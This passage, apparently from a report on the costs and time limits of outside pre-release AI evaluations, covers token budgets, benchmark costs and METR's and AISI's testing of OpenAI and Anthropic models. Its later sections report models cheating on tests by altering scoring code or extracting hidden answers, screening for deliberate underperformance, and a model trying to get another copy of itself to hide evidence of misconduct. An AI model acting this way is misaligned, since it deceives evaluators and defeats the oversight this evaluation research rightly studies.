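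A flat curve has also appeared in hacking tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two models. One of them, called Model E, regularly used up its budget, but a substantially larger budget barely raised its success rate on the benchmark Cybench. Successes came mainly on an easier benchmark, and most took less than 2.5 million tokens. An agent that reaches its limit may have been close to a solution, or it may have been making no progress for hours.

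*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested this more directly. Agents had a stated budget of 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap tools that could process large amounts of work. The researchers then removed the automatic cut-off but still told the agents about the budget. Some agents improved substantially, but for most the main problems remained. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped by choice. One of these agents treated the task as having 49 items when there were millions, and submitted its answer with nearly all of its budget left.

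Researchers also disagree over whether newer models gain more from each extra token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared generations of models and found that performance levelled off at some budget in every release period. The largest useful budget grew over time, in line with AISI's results, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. AISI itself reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

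McFadyen and colleagues looked at where the improvement between model generations came from. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, which included AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and solved tasks more consistently on five of them. They used significantly fewer tokens to reach a solution on only four. Testers therefore can't assume that better models will make long evaluations unnecessary.

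The same token budget may not give different models an equal chance. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A cap of 15 million tokens per task would be above GPT-6 Astra's average but less than half of GLM-5.3's.

Whether a curve has levelled off depends partly on the definition. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or only about 0.3 points for the doubling. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, two successes during that doubling are enough to meet this standard. All ten models met it, which is good evidence that these agents had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but not that they would do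 much better with a much larger budget.

Most published evaluations don't give readers enough information to make even this judgement. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources that reported results on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no limit on wall-clock time.

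## Accounts of what agent evaluations have cost

Most published accounts of evaluation costs concern public benchmarks. Confidential pre-release tests can differ from these in length, staffing and price, so a benchmark's cost is only a rough guide to the cost of a safety evaluation.

### One run per task

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests agents on many benchmarks with the same software and records what each test costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The total covers computing but not staff time. In most cases, each agent tried each task only once.

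*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes sharing evaluation results, estimates that eight runs per task would raise HAL's bill to about $320,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reached a total of $46,000 by adding up the costs that HAL itself had recorded, after the leaderboard had grown. The survey cites this total as an independent reproduction of HAL's $40,000 figure, but it isn't independent, because both come from the same records.

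Ndzomga's total covers 242 passes, in each of which one agent attempted every task in one benchmark. The median pass through a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research, the median was $140 and the maximum $2,829, before any discount for cached text. At median prices, testing one agent once on each of the seven benchmarks Ndzomga lists would cost about $790.

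### Why the same benchmark can cost 400 times as much

On the SWE-bench tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek-R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Much of this spread comes from differences in token prices. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

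The scaffold also affects cost, because it determines how much text the model reads at each step and how many steps it takes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which Exgentic found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. In HAL's best-known example, on a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored 42%. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, this comparison can't separate their effects, though Kapoor and colleagues present the difference as an effect of the scaffold.

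Higher spending often did not improve results. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The high cost of an evaluation is therefore poor evidence that the tester has found the best a model can do.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the limit of their budget once, when they estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole study. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. A safety tester can't substitute another model this way, because they need to evaluate a particular one. The team also had to discard results it had already paid for after finding that a customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

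### Research tasks and the cost of grading

Benchmarks in which agents do AI research can require the tester to rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and to pay for elaborate grading.

In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimate that a 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 costs $400 in tokens, or $8,000 for one run on all 20 papers. Grading adds $66 per paper, for a total of $9,320. The EvalEval survey gives a similar figure, about $9,500. GPU hire at the survey's rate would add $360. Starace and colleagues made three runs per paper in their main experiment, which would cost about $28,000 per model at o1's prices.

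The grading is expensive because each paper has hundreds of criteria, and a second model judges them one at a time. It reads about 50 million tokens per submission, as many as AISI allowed an agent for an entire hacking run. The choice of judge can therefore affect the total cost more than the choice of agent. With o1 as the judge, grading costs about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, twice as much as the agent's runs. Measured against human graders, o1 had an accuracy score of 0.84, while o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. A judge costing $8 per paper scored 0.59, and random guessing scored 0.49. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper.

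MLE-bench asks agents to build models for 75 past competitions on the data science site Kaggle, with up to 24 hours for each. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that one pass through all 75 takes 1,800 GPU hours, and that o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The paper gives no total in dollars, but the EvalEval survey converts these quantities to about $5,500, of which $2,700 is GPU hire at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Chan and colleagues made 16 passes with o1-preview, which would cost about $88,000 at the survey's prices.

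Some of that spending may have made little difference to the results. In tests by Chan and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. A tester could not safely drop the GPU on that evidence, since a more capable agent might make better use of it. Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours per competition helped somewhat more, increasing GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%, but running every competition once at that length takes up to 7,500 GPU hours.

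### Hacking runs of 50 million tokens

Long runs can be cheap. In AISI's March 2026 study, which allowed 50 million tokens per run, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Any run that used its whole budget therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, probably because the agent was mostly rereading cached text, which is billed at a discount. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard tasks, and close to $100 for a few hard tasks.

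| Evaluation | Average cost per run | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, nine benchmarks | $1.84 | The agent's tokens |
| AISI hacking tasks | about $10 | The agent's tokens |
| MLE-bench with o1-preview | about $73 | Tokens and GPU hire |
| PaperBench with o1 | about $466 | Tokens and grading |

AISI says a full evaluation is expensive mainly because of the number of tasks and repeats. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the 1,048 runs that METR made with each model in mid-2025 would cost about $10,500, and the 39,300 runs needed to rule out a success rate above 1% on every task would cost $393,000. At $60 per run, METR's 1,048 runs would cost about $63,000.

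Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If runs cost $10 on average, each success costs about $33 when 30% of runs succeed and $200 when only 5% do. In the tests by AISI and Irregular, cost per success was high at small budgets, where agents rarely succeeded, and fell as the budget grew. It rose again once the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

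AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. This is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but less suitable for judging whether one is possible. A tester who stops at that budget may miss successes that come later in a run, and an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay for the longer run.

### Who pays for the tokens

Academic groups generally have to raise money for their tests, although developers sometimes help. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded Kapoor and colleagues, and OpenAI gave them free credit to test its models. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) tests a new agent on MLE-bench but takes competing agents' scores from earlier publications, because running the complete benchmark was too expensive.

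METR has had a more generous supply of credit, which a model developer provided for free. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that thieves had stolen one of its access keys that March and used about $600,000 of this credit on the developer's public models over three weeks. METR explained that because it was not paying for the tokens, there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and it had no way to set a spending limit on such keys.

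The $600,000 measures the thieves' use, not METR's own evaluations, but it gives some idea of the scale of those evaluations. METR was used to running large ones, so spending of about $200,000 a week did not immediately look suspicious. METR was also used to spurious rate-limit errors when it tested unreleased models, and its usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all staff. The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the incident doesn't show whether developers also waive charges for tests before release.

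Free credit removes one constraint but makes the tester more dependent on the company whose model it is testing. That company can reduce the credit, decline to renew it, or set a rate limit so low that the tester can't use the credit in time.

Developers can devote far more computing to their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that an automated search for ways around the model's safeguards used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours. By comparison, one pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours on a weaker chip.

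### Whether money or time runs out first

Time and staff probably limit testers with free or heavily subsidised tokens more than money does. At $100 an hour, the 175 hours of reading for 1,048 transcripts would cost $17,500, more than the $10,500 for the runs at AISI's average cost per run. Testers also have to find qualified readers in time.

Other accounts describe delays that a larger token budget would not have removed. Starace and colleagues worked at OpenAI, yet they could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of rate limits on Anthropic's service. Writing the grading criteria took several weeks per paper, and they found it hard to train others to do it well. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of machines at once, but they first had to build the system that managed the machines. Before that, setting up a single benchmark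 could take someone a week.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits donors with helping METR hire researchers and operations staff and employ some of its infrastructure contractors full time. During the same period, METR released Hawk, its platform for running very large evaluations. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. That kind of work takes a lot of expert time and relatively few tokens.

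The EvalEval survey argues, by contrast, that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach any technical limit. HAL's decision not to test Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark supports this for academics. For government institutes, the survey relies on benchmark prices and gives no example of an institute that had to stop a test for lack of funds.

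Longer runs could make money a tighter limit for all testers. At $1.20 per million tokens, a run that used all 10 billion tokens allowed on the MirrorCode leaderboard would cost $12,000, and a hundred such runs would cost $1.2 million. Few outside testers could pay that for each new model without help. A run of that size would also take days, so a tester could run out of both money and time.

### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

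Analysts disagree about whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people whose work they do. Both sides use METR's data, but they calculate the cost of an hour's work differently.

The argument that costs are rising starts from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the spending allowed per task. Dividing that spending by the time horizon gives a cost per hour of human work. By this measure, o3 cost about $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, while a human software engineer cost about $120. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that pattern is real, some of the growth in time horizons reflects higher spending, and agents may be too expensive for ordinary use when they first reach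 a new horizon. But the evidence is thin, because the chart includes only a few models and METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older model.

Critics object that this calculation divides the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than that horizon, so the spending limit has to be high enough to cover those longer tasks. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

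The critics instead looked at successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon. These cost about 3% as much as human labour, and the share did not rise from one leading model to the next. When the critics counted only successes that cost less than a thirty-second of the human price, time horizons still doubled about every three months. A weakness of this method is that agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs considerably raised the costs of some reasoning models but produced no clear upward trend.

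The critics' method is better suited to judging whether a company could afford to use agents for routine work, since the company can cap its spending and give up on expensive tasks. A safety tester has less freedom to do so, because the most worrying successes may occur on the longest and hardest tasks, and the budget must be high enough to cover them. The tester also pays for failed runs. Testing could therefore become more expensive even while successful runs stay cheap compared with human labour.

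Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, writes that reasoning models do better when testers spend more on running them, so a thorough and timely evaluation of the newest capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Once a model has reached a given level of performance, however, Cottier estimates that the price of matching it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. He is unsure whether the decline will continue at that rate.

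At those rates, a set of runs that costs $10,000 today would cost about $11 to $1,100 a year later for the same performance. A tester could save nearly all the money by waiting, but by then the capability would be just as cheap for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

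## METR's pre-release evaluations, 2024 to 2026

METR's evaluation reports describe first-hand how one outside tester has worked with limited time and access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of these reports, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked in partnership with the developer on twelve, and tested Chinese models without any company's involvement for the other three. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

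Reports like these can show that a problem occurred, and often why, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because METR chose which difficulties to mention and developers had some control over the text. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

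METR also removed material from its August 2025 report on GPT-5. According to Sato, a member of METR's staff, this included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of what METR had asked OpenAI. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

### Two weeks with the first o1 models

In August 2024 OpenAI gave METR access to its first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September. That gave it two weeks in all but only six days with o1-preview. METR's report came out on 12 September.

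METR ran the two o1 models as agents on its existing suite of multi-step tasks. With a basic scaffold, both struggled to use tools and respond to their output, although they seemed better than public models at planning and at writing code in one step. METR then adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, did with METR's ordinary scaffold.

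METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities in the time it had, even though that score would have been reassuring on its own. It was uncertain because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models' reasoning was strong. METR believed that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations, and that more compute during each run or a little extra training would improve results.

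METR also tested o1-preview on seven difficult AI research tasks, and the agent made real progress on two. This was somewhat worse than the best public model, but slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

This is the clearest case of METR running short of time. With a few more weeks, METR could have repaired more of the fixable failures, tried other scaffolds and repeated the research tasks on a faster connection. It might still not have found an upper bound, but it would have known whether further work was producing large gains.

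### An earlier version of o1

METR had similar problems when it tested the full o1 model later in 2024. According to OpenAI, METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint, again with a scaffold adapted to the model, and found that it performed about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt. METR did not consider this a good upper bound on the model's abilities, partly because it judged about 70% of the failures likely to be spurious. Some occurred because the agent used its tools incorrectly.

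If an agent fails 60 of 100 runs and 70% of the failures are spurious, 42 runs failed for fixable reasons. The measured success rate is 40%, but the rate after repairs could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. The top of this range is unlikely, since an agent that gets past a broken tool may still fail at the next step. METR would have to make the repairs and rerun the tasks to learn the actual rate.

METR also lacked information about the tool-use formats OpenAI had used in training. If a model was trained to write commands in one format and the scaffold uses another, the agent can fail at tasks it has the skill to complete. Looking for the right format by trial and error takes a tester days, but the developer already knows it. OpenAI could therefore have saved METR some of the time it needed by supplying this information.

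Testers who only have access to an earlier checkpoint may underestimate the released model, because a model can improve a lot late in development. In OpenAI's hacking tests of o1-preview, a near-final version given 12 attempts at each task completed 26.7% of the tasks from high-school competitions and 2.5% of those from professional ones. The final version completed 43.0% and 7.3%.

On 31 January 2025, when o1 was already available to the public, METR published its own report on the model, together with results for a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

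### Reports on launch day and afterwards

METR has often published its report on the day a model came out. Its GPT-4.5 report appeared on 27 February 2025, the same day as the OpenAI (2025) system card announcing the model's release, and its Claude Opus 5.5 report appeared on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. But its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report came out on 4 April 2025, well over a month after the model's release. A later report leaves more time for checking but comes too late to affect the release.

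METR limited its April 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to finish by launch day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had done the work in "a relatively short time" and tested the models only with simple scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. It also said that testing capabilities before deployment was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

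A simple scaffold is quick to set up and makes models easier to compare, but METR's experience with o1-preview showed that it can make a capable model look weak. Reusing tasks also saves time, because evaluators don't have to build and check new ones during the access window, but it helps with comparisons only if the tasks stay the same. METR updated its task set before testing o3 and o4-mini. A reader's comment under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* quotes METR's warning that the results were therefore not directly comparable with those it had published earlier. Rerunning the older models on the new tasks would have made the results comparable, but would have required more runs.

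METR labelled this evaluation preliminary, as it had its evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024. Readers can infer from the label that more work would probably raise the scores, but not by how much. For GPT-4o, METR also sorted 152 failed runs by whether the agent's mistake was real, spurious or a tradeoff, which gives readers some idea of how far repairs might raise the score.

### Developers' own statements about GPT-5

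METR relied more on information from inside OpenAI for GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR gained access to the model's reasoning, which it screened with another AI model. This screening uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR also gave OpenAI an assurance checklist, a set of questions about how OpenAI had trained and tested the model. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

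METR used the checklist again three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model and that it had told METR about any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Accurate information about such techniques and tools could save a tester weeks of trying different scaffolds, since OpenAI's staff had worked with the model for much longer than METR had.

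METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a favourable result, and even an honest developer can overlook a better scaffold. The statements therefore make it less likely that METR missed something OpenAI knew, but they don't rule out improvements that nobody had found.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a log of when METR received access and information. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected the report's main results after that warning, sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

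The evaluation lasted about two weeks, but METR had only two days between the warning and the draft. Four of the 11-hour runs in the earlier illustration could be done back to back in 48 hours. METR could probably repeat its tests so quickly because it already had its tasks, scaffold and scoring methods, and had practised on the early checkpoint. A tester who had spent the first week setting up would have had no results from the corrected model when the draft was due.

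The main test used 170 software tasks, including 90 from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and others from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR ran 385 attempts on these two sets, or at most about four per task on average. It had run eight per task with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, when it had no launch date to meet. METR doesn't say whether time was the reason for the difference. With four attempts, the standard error for a single task can be as high as 25 percentage points, though the standard error of the average over all the tasks is much smaller.

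METR allowed each run up to 32 million tokens, the largest budget it had used in its evaluations. It needed the larger budget because OpenAI's interface had no option for generating several responses at once, which made the scaffold use more tokens per action. METR observed that the agent used the extra tokens productively but gained only modestly beyond 5 million, so the token budget probably did not limit the result.

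METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then tested how much this estimate depended on choices it had made.

METR's staff read many of the failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks, which had ambiguous instructions or needed tools that the agent lacked. Excluding these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR acknowledged that this method is biased, because it looks for faulty tasks only among failures. Excluding the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the faults hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

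METR also tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex. Both seemed to do worse than METR's, and with Codex the estimated time horizon was below an hour. But METR ran them on somewhat different tasks for technical reasons, and could not complete an exact comparison in the time available for the assessment.

METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no evidence of deliberate underperformance, but the sample was small. Only 31 transcripts came from RE-Bench, including 11 from an early checkpoint, and none came from HCAST. In a separate test, the automated monitor METR used had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. METR wrote that it hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

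Two further tasks were to build a stargazing program and a text-based adventure game, each of which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR ran the final model twice and the early checkpoint three times on each task, and all ten runs failed. Even if both versions had the same ability, five failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The runs therefore show that the model was unreliable on long projects, but they are weak evidence that it could not complete one.

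### A wide safety margin instead of a precise estimate

Despite this uncertainty, METR firmly concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to pose either of two dangers, speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or being able to acquire and defend the resources to keep itself running without human help. It concluded the same about OpenAI models that stayed on trend over the following six months.

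The argument depended on a wide margin. METR projected the growth in OpenAI's time horizons, using the 97.5th percentile as a worst case, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models in internal use 60 days before their release. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR set its final upper bound at 20 hours. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger, partly because agents usually do worse in real work than on tidy test tasks.

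The margin was wide enough that METR did not need to know whether the current horizon was two hours or five. Such a margin makes a short evaluation far more useful, but only while models remain well below the danger level. METR's judgement of where that level lies is uncertain, and its projection excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

Part of the margin soon disappeared. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and in May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for the model, above the worst case METR had projected for April. This does not strictly refute the projection, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since revised its tasks, but it shows how quickly a margin can shrink when the leading models improve this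 fast.

### Too few long tasks

METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's time horizon because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A longer access window would not have changed this.

To estimate a 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks shorter and longer than that horizon. If the model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR can only guess where the success rate would fall to 50%. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) states that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR must build much longer ones. In November 2025, METR still had very few tasks of more than 20 hours. Of the five examples it gave, two were hypothetical and three were still in development.

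METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 update that expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The original study had appeared about ten months earlier. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow almost sixfold in that time, while METR's supply of long tasks roughly doubled.

New tasks are slow to produce because METR needs to measure how long they take a person. If three people each attempt twenty 20-hour tasks, the attempts alone take 1,200 hours of skilled work, and someone must first write the instructions, build the scoring program and look for loopholes. Testers have to finish all this before the access window opens. Once such tasks exist, the length of the window will matter more, because long tasks tend to need long runs.

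When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a few months before it tested Mythos Preview, it tried to find the longest time horizon its suite could measure. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. These figures are too high for any real agent, because they combine each agent's luckiest results and may include cheating. They suggest that the suite was already close to its limit.

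Evaluators can also test a model on a single large piece of research. The web page *METR* reports that METR gave a pre-release version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test the ideas that Mythos Preview discovered. Time constraints, too little hypothesis testing and overconfident conclusions limited what Mythos Preview achieved.

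The problem was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the solution. But one problem is too few to estimate a time horizon reliably, because a model might do much better or worse on the next one.

### Cheating on the tests

Even long tasks with known human completion times are of little use if the model scores well without doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or that found an existing solution. METR had tried out its tasks on people and agents to make them hard to cheat on, but newer models still found loopholes.

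METR usually counts a run as a failure if the agent succeeded by cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of the 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon by about an hour. This didn't affect METR's conclusion, because both estimates were far below 20 hours.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

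| How METR scored cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 50% time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 2 hours 45 minutes | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| As success | about 3 hours 48 minutes | more than 270 hours |
| Runs left out | not reported | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |

Each of the three ways to score runs with cheating has a weakness. If METR counts them as failures, it treats the model as unable to do a task it might have completed honestly, and if it counts them as successes, it credits the model with skills it may not have. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

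METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In a simple version of this model, h is the time horizon, t is the length of a task and b describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, and a curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the eight-hour figure to 80% and leaves the one-hour figure unchanged, the curve becomes much flatter and crosses 50% at about 280 hours, without any new successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can therefore change an estimate more than twentyfold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter horizon, in a range where METR had many more tasks, so the decision whether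 to count cheating as success had less effect on its estimate.

METR did not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than a successful measurement would have been, because OpenAI's scores were not independent and no one can tell from a past trend whether a new model has departed from it.

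With more time, METR could have rewritten the instructions, closed the loopholes and repeated the affected runs. This might have reduced the cheating, since METR believes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often models cheat. But each round would have taken more days, and a capable model might have found new loopholes. A lasting fix would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, which METR would have to build before it received the model. METR's report gives no dates for its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't judge how many rounds would have been possible.

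### Evidence that only the developer has

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. METR had received much less help with o1, when it did not know the model's tool-use formats. But even with access to a model and its reasoning, a tester learns little about how the model behaves inside the company.

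METR learned about that behaviour from incidents that OpenAI chose to share. In some of them, the model had tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of its misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected this, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. But if a later model produced fewer incidents, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that it could not determine which through a traditional pre-release evaluation, because that would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

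The same difficulty had already limited what METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered. METR had assessed the risk that GPT-5 might sabotage work inside the company that built it, but it did not repeat the general assessment for the newer model because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer. An extra month of outside access to the model would not have provided that cooperation, which is one reason METR has since begun to place its own staff inside AI companies.

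## Government institutes, other outside testers and press reports on testing time

Government institutes and nonprofits other than METR have also described running short of time for testing, and in 2025 people at OpenAI complained to the press about these limits.

### The joint test of o1

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests of the model's skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They called the findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities".

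The early version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Their staff adjusted the prompts and environments on practice tasks, ran the full set of tests, and then repeated both steps because some faults remained. The institutes still wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

In the American hacking tests, each agent had ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with at most 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, and the best earlier model solved 35%, a difference of four tasks. In the British tests, o1 solved 79% of the tasks rated suitable for a technical non-expert, while the best earlier model solved 90%. o1's lower score could reflect chance or the remaining tool faults. More runs with a repaired model could have distinguished between these explanations.

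The institutes mention a limited period of access but don't give its length. They expected a longer evaluation, with more resources and more agent designs, to reach clearer conclusions. They spent significantly less than it would have cost to have people do the tasks, and well below the budget METR's protocol advised. They acknowledged that this low spending might have led them to underestimate what the models could do.

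### About a week with Claude models

Later reports more often include dates. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. Chen used an AI model for the research, checked parts of the research himself, and advises readers to verify details in the original documents.

Chen quotes Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* as stating that UK AISI received an early version of the model on 22 September 2025. Anthropic launched it seven days later. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also tested the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that the testers had worked at fairly short notice.

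The testers probably had less than the full seven days, because their findings had to reach Anthropic before the launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the time as one week in one passage and less than a week in a footnote. Chen attributes the shorter figure to a study by Stein and colleagues, apparently by mistake, since Chen's quotation matches the footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

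UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November 2025 and ending about three days before the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026.

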